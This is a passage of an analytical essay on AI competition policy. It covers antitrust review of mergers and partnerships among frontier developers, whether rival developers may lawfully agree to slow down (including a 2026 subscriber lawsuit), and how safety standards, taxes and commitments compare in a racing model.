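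Expert opinion can't substitute for evidence on whether having fewer developers is safer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 percent on average, or below 10 percent if developers and governments took practical precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts were judging races between states as well as between companies, and the survey had no question on whether two developers would be safer than five.

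Frontier AI is close to a single world market, so researchers cannot compare a city that has two developers with a city that has three. They could instead compare products that a newcomer threatens more with products it threatens less. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, competed directly with OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems in steps, but not with image generators. If developers then shortened testing for models like o1 more than for image generators, competition would be a more likely cause than general technical progress. Researchers would need to know when each developer finished training a model, how long it tested the model, and what it fixed before release. Developers do not consistently publish this information, although release dates are public.

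## Antitrust and the number of AI developers

Competition authorities have to rule on mergers and partnerships without this evidence, and the concentration paradox gives them reason to doubt their usual preference for more rivals.

### What the authorities want

In AI, as in other markets, antitrust authorities want lower prices and more innovation. They pay special attention to the inputs a developer needs to compete, such as chips, cloud computing, data, skilled staff and a way to reach customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority called in 2023 for open access to these inputs and a mix of open and closed models. A year later, the regulator warned that firms with critical inputs might restrict access to them, that established companies might distort the market, and that partnerships might extend those companies'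 dominance. US, UK and EU authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement in July 2024.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The investors received equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could leave other developers short of computing power and talent, make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to change suppliers, and give the investors confidential information that would help them build competing models. The staff did not claim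 that anyone had broken the law.

These partnerships may also weaken the motive to race. If a company owns 20 percent of a rival, it loses 20 cents for every dollar of profit it takes from that rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a stake corresponds to lower enmity, which makes teams more careful. A stake that worries an antitrust authority could therefore make a race slightly safer.

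In 2026 the US Department of Justice asked about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Officials wanted to know whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They also explored whether Nvidia had offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and another type of processor. Such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. In September the European Commission adopted guidelines on how dominant firms shut out rivals, including through exclusive dealing and refusal to supply, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). The guidelines are not specific to AI.

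These actions mostly protect access for smaller and newer companies, and none concerns a merger between frontier developers. In Qi's example, the second and third firms add most of the danger, so helping a fifth adds little. Better access to chips would matter more if it helped a trailing developer catch up with the leaders.

### Why the market may concentrate anyway

Even with active antitrust enforcement, rising training costs could mean that the market supports only a few frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If all developers together earn $60 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier, the market can support six. If training costs triple in a year and earnings double, it can support four, and after another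 such year only two. If earnings also tripled, it could still support six. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

A developer with more users can also collect more data to improve its model, and a better model can attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra do not think this data is the main source of better quality, however. They mention work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that trailing firms can even benefit if extra data soon adds little.

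They describe a second loop, in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one. If the leader's model makes its researchers 50 percent faster and a rival's makes them 20 percent faster, the leader does in 12 months what takes the rival 15. The leader's next model then widens the gap again, unless further progress becomes much harder.

No developer has yet established a lasting lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat OpenAI's original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But some smaller companies were already giving up their independence. Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai.

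Vipra and Korinek proposed a two-part answer in 2023. Antitrust authorities would keep the market contestable, so that a newcomer could still enter and win customers if the leaders served them badly. Regulators would set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, because a firm with few rivals faces less pressure from customers.

Keeping the market contestable works against the safety that concentration would bring according to the paradox. In Qi's example, even a much slower rival makes the leader release earlier. If newcomers can enter easily, a lone developer also has reason to hurry, and most of the safety has to come from regulation.

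The remedies in Korinek and Vipra's later paper would affect the race differently. Common technical standards would make it easier for business customers to switch, which reduces the reward for being first. Compulsory sharing of research results would help other developers catch up, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that if AI becomes dangerous enough, society may have to give up some benefits of a competitive market.

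### How merger review treats safety

The European Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 and planned to finish them by the end of the year, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The EU legal test remains whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. The US test is similar, and turns on whether a merger may substantially lessen competition.

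Companies can argue that a merger has benefits, which lawyers call efficiencies. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), the draft requires these benefits to be well supported by evidence, large enough to outweigh the harm to competition, and merger-specific, meaning that the companies could not get them without merging. A shared safety laboratory would probably not be merger-specific, because two developers can share a laboratory by contract.

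It is less clear whether harm to non-customers counts. The draft recognizes efficiencies that benefit society at large, which Mondaq's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal An Evolution In EU Merger Control* calls a significant departure from current policy. Preventing accidents that hurt non-customers would seem to qualify. But the draft was written with European competitiveness and secure supplies in mind, and even these aims count only within the competition test, according to Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026). A safety argument would probably face the same limit.

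Merging companies would also find it awkward to claim the benefit described by the paradox, because it comes from the loss of rivalry itself, whereas ordinary efficiencies come from combining the companies' resources. The draft lists delays to overlapping research projects and slower innovation across the industry as possible harms of a merger, so a developer that promised to release its next model a year later would be giving the Commission evidence against the deal.

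The companies might reply that they can slow down together only by merging, since an agreement between rivals could break antitrust law. The Commission could answer that a legal minimum standard would cause the same delay while keeping both companies independent.

### A merger of two frontier developers

Suppose three equally capable developers each have a third of the market, and two of them want to merge. Their combined share of 67 percent falls in the draft's "very high" band, which starts at 50 percent. The draft also has an "innovation shield" that protects some acquisitions of small, innovative companies. It would not cover this merger, because the companies are large and only one rival would remain, while the shield requires at least three where research projects overlap.

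The Cournot model estimates the effect on prices. Suppose that if developers sold AI at cost, it would be worth $160 billion a year more to customers than they paid for it. With three developers, customers keep $90 billion of that gain, and with two they keep $71 billion. The merger therefore costs them $19 billion a year. About $11 billion of this goes to the developers as extra profit, and the other $8 billion is lost because customers buy less.

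Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that an AI system does $1 trillion of damage to outsiders. If the paradox holds, the merger might lower that chance to 2 percent, and outsiders would gain $10 billion a year on average. This reduction is close to the one in Qi's example, where the harm from the first release falls by about a third when there are two firms instead of three. If the paradox does not hold, the chance stays at 3 percent and outsiders gain nothing.

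| Yearly effect of the merger | Paradox accepted | Paradox rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | −$19 billion | −$19 billion |
| Outsiders | +$10 billion | 0 |
| Customers and outsiders together | −$9 billion | −$19 billion |
| Developers' profits | +$11 billion | +$11 billion |
| Everyone | +$2 billion | −$8 billion |

If the authority rejects the paradox, it should block the merger whichever of these groups it considers. If it accepts the paradox, the decision depends on which groups it counts. Under a test that counts only customers, the authority would block the merger even if the merger removed all danger to outsiders. Adding the outsiders' gain still leaves a loss of $9 billion. The merger passes only if the authority also counts the developers' extra profit, but merger review exists largely to stop companies from profiting at their customers' expense in this way.

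Customers and outsiders become harder to separate as the possible harm grows, because a disaster that affected everyone would hurt nearly all the customers too. If half of the $10 billion in damage fell on the developers' own customers, a test that considered only customers would count $5 billion.

The result also depends on how large an accident the authority expects. If the damage were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, outsiders would gain $100 billion a year, and the merger would easily pass any test that counts their gains. The Commission would have to choose between estimates that differ tenfold, with no accident of that size to learn from. Since it requires solid evidence for claimed benefits, it would probably block the merger even if the companies were right.

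It would also have to trust the merged company to spend the extra time on safety, which the merger does not oblige it to do. A mistake would be hard to reverse, because business secrets may pass between the companies before anyone can undo the deal. If both merging developers were behind the leader, the merger could even increase the danger by closing the gap.

### What the authorities have studied

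Competition authorities have little research of their own to use in such a case. Choi and colleagues list reports on the AI market published in 2023 and 2024 by authorities in Portugal, France, the UK and Japan, and find that none systematically examined how competition and AI safety affect each other. They suggest that authorities may consider safety outside their responsibilities, or may want to lower barriers to entry so that their countries keep up in a global race.

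The finding also appears to fit the later American work. The FTC's January 2025 report identifies access to inputs, the cost of switching suppliers and sensitive business information as areas to watch, and has no separate chapter on safety. The questions about Nvidia that NDTV describes concern rivals, leverage and distribution.

This gap matters more for some decisions than for others. An authority can decide whether Nvidia has tied the sale of one chip to another without a theory of AI disasters, but it would need one to review a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the effect on safety could be larger than any effect on prices.

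### Whether faster progress is a benefit

Some critics think, for reasons unrelated to safety, that authorities already intervene too much. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) argues that "naïve regulatory policies" slow AI down and large firms do not. Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that mergers in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing often coincided with more research spending or better innovation, and that technologies tended to spread more widely after large companies bought them. He accepts that results vary, but wants those who would block a deal to bear the burden of proof.

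The International Center for Law & Economics's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* adds that the AI market has not settled on a winner. Cloud agreements and minority investments may help smaller developers get what they need to compete, so banning these deals early could protect today's leaders. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) warns that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". Ferguson still wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition, but he dismissed the report's areas to watch as speculation.

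Barbini and Renié (2026) read the evidence on mergers differently. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, published on the blog of the European consumer organisation BEUC, they argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between prices and costs. Their claim covers mergers in general, while Jamison's best examples come from technology.

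Both sides treat faster innovation as a benefit. For people who fear that AI capabilities are outrunning safety work, it can be the danger. If Barbini and Renié are right, a merger of frontier developers might slow progress, which is a cost to consumers and possibly a gain for safety. If Jamison is right, the merged company might progress faster than either company did alone, and the merger would not buy the extra time that the paradox predicts. (Slower innovation is not all gain for safety either, since it can also mean slower progress on safeguards.)

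A merger can also speed up development while delaying release. Suppose two rivals each take 12 months to build a model and then test it for one month. After merging, they build it in 10 months and test it for four, because they are less worried about being beaten. The public gets the model a month later, after three more months of testing. But the model exists two months earlier, which increases the risk from accidents inside the company or theft of the model. An antitrust authority that looked only at research spending or release dates would miss part of the effect.

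## May rival developers agree to slow down?

Two developers that want more time for testing could agree to slow down without merging. Antitrust law is usually harsher on such an agreement than on a merger, because a merger at least combines the companies' staff and equipment, while the agreement may do nothing except reduce competition between them.

### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, since a factory that promises its output to one buyer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore ban only unreasonable restraints, and they use two tests to identify them.

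Under the per se rule, a court condemns some agreements between competitors without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A good motive is no defense, so three carmakers that agree to build 10 percent fewer cars break the law even if they only want cleaner air. Under the rule of reason, a court examines the agreement's purpose and effects to decide whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

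A restriction that would be illegal on its own may be lawful as a necessary part of a genuine joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. If two developers open a shared laboratory to test each other's unreleased models, they may have to promise not to copy what they see. The promise limits competition, but the laboratory couldn't work without it, so a court would apply the rule of reason. A promise to release nothing for a year is much harder to defend as ancillary, because the laboratory can run its tests without it.

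Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer can slow down alone. It can also slow down because it sees a rival doing so, as long as each decides independently. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. But a court can infer an unsigned agreement from what companies say and do.

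The Department of Justice can bring civil and criminal cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. States and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A federal agency's promise not to sue therefore only partly protects a company.

### The engineers' safety argument

The Supreme Court considered a problem similar to the concentration paradox in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee.

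The Society defended the rule as a safety measure. It argued that clients would choose the lowest bid, that engineers would then spend less time and care on their designs, and that the resulting buildings and bridges could endanger the public. In Qi's model, too, competition shortens safety work, which harms outsiders.

The Court considered the Society's argument about danger irrelevant, so it did not decide whether the argument was right. Justice Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and Stevens called the Society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous can ask Congress for an exemption. Stevens added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause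 serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law.

An American court would probably reject the concentration paradox as a defense for the same reason, even if the evidence for it were strong. Avoiding the per se rule would not help the developers, because the Court rejected the engineers' argument under the rule of reason.

The ruling does not forbid cooperation that improves competition. If buyers can't tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one, a shared test that lets them compare models encourages developers to compete on safety, and a court can count that as a benefit.

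The Court was just as strict in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990). Lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defense, but the Court applied the per se rule. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement if a court decides the agreement's only purpose is to restrict output.

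### European law and the carmakers

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes an agreement to slow AI development almost exactly.

Article 101(3) allows an agreement that meets four conditions, which the companies must prove:

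- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- its restrictions are indispensable to achieving that benefit;
- it does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

A safety defense has a better chance under EU competition law than in an American court. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to the public, such as cleaner air, can count as benefits to consumers if the people who buy the product and those who benefit largely overlap. Developers could argue that preventing an AI disaster benefits all their customers. They would have more trouble showing that their agreement was indispensable if a law could achieve the same thing, and that it preserved enough competition if every leading developer had joined.

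Agreements between competitors can also make products less safe, as the Commission's 2021 case against German carmakers shows. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

The companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far cars should travel between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

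The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on the software that controlled the dose.

AI developers could make the same mistake with a common safety standard. Suppose the law requires 60 hours of a safety test, and one developer would run 80 to impress its customers. If all the developers agree to run only 60, safety falls. An agreement that sets a minimum and leaves each developer free to do more is less likely to reduce safety.

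### Four kinds of cooperation

The table ranks four kinds of cooperation by legal risk in the United States, based on analyses by Felstead, Holland & Knight and Mondaq.

| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | A developer warns its rivals about a new way around safeguards | Low |
| Common tests | Developers design a shared test of hacking ability, and each decides how to use its results | Low to moderate |
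| Joint release threshold | No developer releases a model that fails the test | High |
| Joint limit on capability growth | Developers cap the computing power they use for training | Highest |

A warning about an attack reveals little about prices or business plans. The antitrust risk rises if developers share more than they need to, for example if access to a rival's unreleased model reveals its launch date.

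Common tests are riskier because they can exclude competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass. A test that costs $20 million to run is a small expense for OpenAI but could keep a start-up out of the market.

The antitrust risk of a joint release threshold depends on how the developers arrange it. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it, and other developers stop working on similar models until they have adequate safeguards.

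Developers face little antitrust risk if each decides for itself whether to stop. If they sign a contract to stop together, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat it as an illegal output restriction. Developers could instead separately hire the same outside auditor and each promise to stop if the auditor finds a dangerous model at any of them. One developer's failed test would still halt the others' work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would make it easier to argue for the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, developers do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

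The developers might also cite NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984). The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to restrictions on televised college football because teams have to agree on some rules to have a game to sell. AI companies would have difficulty making the same argument, since they already sell their models without a joint threshold.

A joint limit on capability growth carries the most risk because it restricts the improvements that customers pay for. Felstead also sees a possible problem in OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that came close to building AGI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the project would probably require an agreement with a rival.

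### The request for a waiver

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They called on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes the statement to the companies themselves. The difference matters legally because an employee who signs a letter does not necessarily commit their employer.

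In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

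He proposed three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Anthropic could take only the first step without anyone else's cooperation, and that letting outsiders watch its work would not slow that work down.

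Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He suggested that the government mediate their talks or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. But a waiver for conversations might not cover the resulting limit on progress. An agency also needs authority from Congress to create an exemption that binds private plaintiffs.

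Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait "for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work to give the public confidence in AI safety. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

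### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in a federal court in California. In Buist v. Anthropic, they claim the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and say the agreement makes these subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

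The subscribers argue that rivals may not lawfully "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their argument is close to the ruling in Professional Engineers. If the subscribers can prove an agreement to slow down, the companies will find it hard to defend it on safety grounds.

That agreement may be difficult to prove. The subscribers rely on public statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Musk's whole reply to Amodei was "Dario is right." Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to adopt embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither fully endorsed the plan. None of the public statements sets a speed limit, a duration or a penalty for noncompliance.

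Lehane's statement is stronger evidence because it concerns actual work between rivals. But companies can work together on safety for weeks without promising to slow down, so the case may depend on what they discussed.

The companies can also argue that they were asking the government to act. Since a 1961 case about railroads, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors that jointly ask for a law, even one that would restrict competition. This protection should cover the request for a waiver but would not cover a private agreement the companies made in the meantime.

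The subscribers must also show harm. They sued six days after Amodei's essay, too soon for a slowdown to have affected their subscriptions much. The defendants kept releasing models afterward, and Anthropic's November model cost less than its predecessor. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of a joint plan, because each followed an incident involving its own systems.

According to Stan, the subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. A company trying to obey the law might make the same request. If a court accepted the subscribers' reading, other companies would have a reason not to request waivers.

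No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether the case can proceed. The lawsuit therefore shows that companies can be sued over pacing, but not that they broke the law.

### Who wants an exemption

Most current and former antitrust officials who have commented oppose an exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use both to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.

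Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work anyway. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, also thought existing law left enough room for such work. He offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concrete concern.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Semafor reported. Regulatory capture means companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In August 2026 Sacks said Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Both remarks came before the waiver request and concerned regulation. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow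 the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, according to Fortune (2026).

The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of pushing for regulation that favors them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still want to find a way for companies to hold safety talks.

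These suspicions are reasonable, because a slowdown can save money for the developers who agree to it. If three developers each spend $10 billion a year on training and agree to halve that spending, together they save $15 billion a year, even if they do no extra safety work. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", an assurance that both a sincere developer and a cartel would want.

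The moat argument is weaker against a voluntary slowdown by the leaders alone, because smaller developers could keep going and catch up. The danger Ferguson describes is greater if the leaders help write rules that slow everyone, or set safety tests that only large companies can afford.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a November survey of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents even the agencies from weighing safety against competition. The survey is useful for its arguments, but it is a poor measure of expert opinion because the Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names or a count.

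Felstead makes the fullest case for reform. He accepts that most joint testing and sharing of safety information is probably legal already, but fears that the risk of an investigation or lawsuit deters companies. He suggests modest changes to existing law, such as allowing pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

### The existing routes

A developer that wants certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it will not state its intentions. Even a favorable letter does not prevent a later lawsuit by the department, a state or a customer. Felstead wrote in 2025 that the frontier developers had not yet asked for a letter, possibly because an unclear reply would leave them worse off.

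The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason when companies carry out a contract for a qualifying joint venture. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead expects the law to cover a shared project to design tests. But the law excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably does not cover a joint pause.

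The model for sharing threat data is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies wrote that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about attacks, as long as they kept it separate from prices, output and business plans. Congress added an antitrust exemption for this kind of sharing in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of frontier AI models. The draft would protect a company that warns its rivals about a danger, but it does not clearly protect an agreement to stop training.

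The Defense Production Act may offer another route. Felstead notes that it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and that companies may then have a defense against antitrust claims. The government would then have to approve a slowdown, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for one.

The two agencies currently offer no general guidance on cooperation between competitors. They published guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines had "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to reduce competition. One zone covered joint research if at least three comparable independent efforts remained, and another covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less.

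They began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not published one by July, according to aicentral. Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", but he opposes an exemption for AI. Restoring the old safety zones would not help the leading developers much, because together they have too much of the market and too few comparable rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics has proposed a 25 percent limit for joint research, which would probably also be too low to cover them.

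In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November. As of early December, there appears to be no guidance on pacing and no exemption from Congress.

In November, Amodei (2026) took a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would include pacing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. If Congress required the slowdown, companies could follow it without making a private agreement, so they would not need an antitrust waiver for that part of the plan. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's view that obeying such a law should not protect developers from liability for harm.

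### Is an exemption necessary?

Kanter and Woodward are probably right that developers can share threat data and design common tests without an antitrust exemption. Neither activity requires them to stop competing, and the authorities have accepted similar work on cybersecurity. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but they would have to show that the cooperation harmed competition.

The claim is much weaker for a binding agreement to limit capability growth. Kanter's phrase "legitimate collaboration" does not settle whether slowing down together is legitimate. Under *Professional Engineers*, the companies couldn't defend the agreement by showing that competition had made AI dangerous. They would need an exemption, approval under another law, or a legal requirement to slow down.

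Whether rival developers should get an antitrust exemption depends on what their agreement would achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, an agreement helps mainly when the danger to the firms is moderate. Firms can also sometimes keep to a safe pace just by watching each other, which antitrust law allows if each firm decides independently.

An exemption could also do harm. The carmakers used technical meetings to hold back cleaner exhaust, and AI developers could use safety talks to avoid spending money on better models or safeguards. Felstead's conditions would reduce this risk, since a public agreement with a time limit is easier to check than a private one. A regulator would still need access to the companies' internal systems to find out whether they used the extra time for safety work.

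### Does uncertainty stop useful cooperation?

Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". This is direct evidence that at least one developer considered the law an obstacle. But Anthropic wanted the rules changed, and it did not name a project there that it had abandoned. Felstead argues that developers avoid deeper cooperation out of fear, but does not document a case either.

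Developers have cooperated despite the legal uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. That March, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about risks. In 2026, when no general guidelines were in force, OpenAI and Anthropic's negotiations over a testing deal reached the contract stage. The uncertainty may still have narrowed the cooperation. The 2025 tests, for example, covered only released models, while tests of unreleased models would be more useful for safety but also more competitively sensitive.

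A rough calculation shows how large the financial risk could be. Suppose 40 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. The subscribers lose $480 million a year, and triple damages come to $1.44 billion. If the companies think they have a 5 percent chance of losing, the expected cost is $72 million. That is small compared with the annual revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it may be enough to stop a minor safety project that earns nothing. Lawyers may also worry about having to hand over internal documents, and executives about prosecution if a court could see the project as an output restriction.

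Legal uncertainty probably discourages some useful cooperation, but there is little evidence that it is the main obstacle. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models secret, and these would remain if the law were perfectly clear. The companies could easily test the legal explanation by accepting Woodward's offer of a meeting. If they bring him a specific plan for joint tests and he approves it, they will have one less reason not to go ahead. His approval would not settle whether a joint slowdown is legal, and the main obstacle to a slowdown is the law itself.

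## Rules that could protect safety without reducing competition

A law can hold every developer to the same safety requirement without a merger or a private agreement between rivals. If such a law works, antitrust authorities can keep seeking more competitors without making AI less safe. In Qi's model, one kind of rule has this effect.

### Taxes, commitments and standards

Qi compares several rules in the two-firm example, where the best release date for society is 2.64. A tax charges each firm at release for the harm its system does. Credible commitments are public promises, backed by a penalty, not to release before a certain date. A minimum standard bans release until a system reaches a set quality.

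| Rule | First release | Quality at release | Welfare (Qi) | Welfare if a second firm may wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 | 0.06 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 | 0.41 |
| Credible commitments | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

The last column is recalculated and differs from Qi's figures only where the second firm earns more by waiting. With either set of figures, the tax closes about 54 percent of the gap between no rule and the best outcome.

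The tax makes a poor early product less profitable, so firms start racing later. But a firm that releases a day before its rival pays almost the same tax as it would a day later, and still gets 70 percent of the market instead of half. (Qi's formula also multiplies the tax by market share, so a firm with 70 percent of the market pays for only 70 percent of the harm. Charging for all of it would move the first release only to 0.87.)

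A standard set at 2.64 makes it illegal to release before that date. Since 2.64 is later than 2.40, the date a lone firm would choose, neither firm gains by waiting longer, and both release on the first legal day.

The standard works for any number of firms. Without a rule, going from two firms to five moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.08, whereas under the standard all five release at 2.64. Each release then causes harm of only 0.005, so the five together cause about 0.026. In this model, a well-enforced standard almost completely removes the conflict between safety and competition policy.

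A weak standard can reduce welfare, although Qi claims that any standard between the unregulated quality and the best one improves it. Suppose firms can meet the standard at time 0.65. If both release then and split the market equally, each earns 0.224, slightly more than the 0.215 from waiting until 2.40. Both therefore release a mediocre system at 0.65, and welfare is −0.06, compared with +0.06 without a standard. A standard that firms cannot meet before about 0.74 avoids this problem.

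Commitments work nearly as well as the standard if firms keep them. If two firms have promised to wait until 2.40, one that releases a day early raises its profit from 0.36 to 0.50, so the penalty must be at least 40 percent of the profit it would have earned by keeping its promise. With five firms, breaking the promise raises a firm's market share from 20 to 70 percent, so the penalty must be two and a half times the profit from keeping it. Unlike a legal standard, commitments therefore become harder to sustain as more firms enter the market.

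Rivals must also notice when a firm breaks its promise. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares versions of developers' safety policies, found that Anthropic had removed a commitment to delete model weights (a model's trained parameters) from its policy. The company had announced it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one.

### Do mandatory delays backfire?

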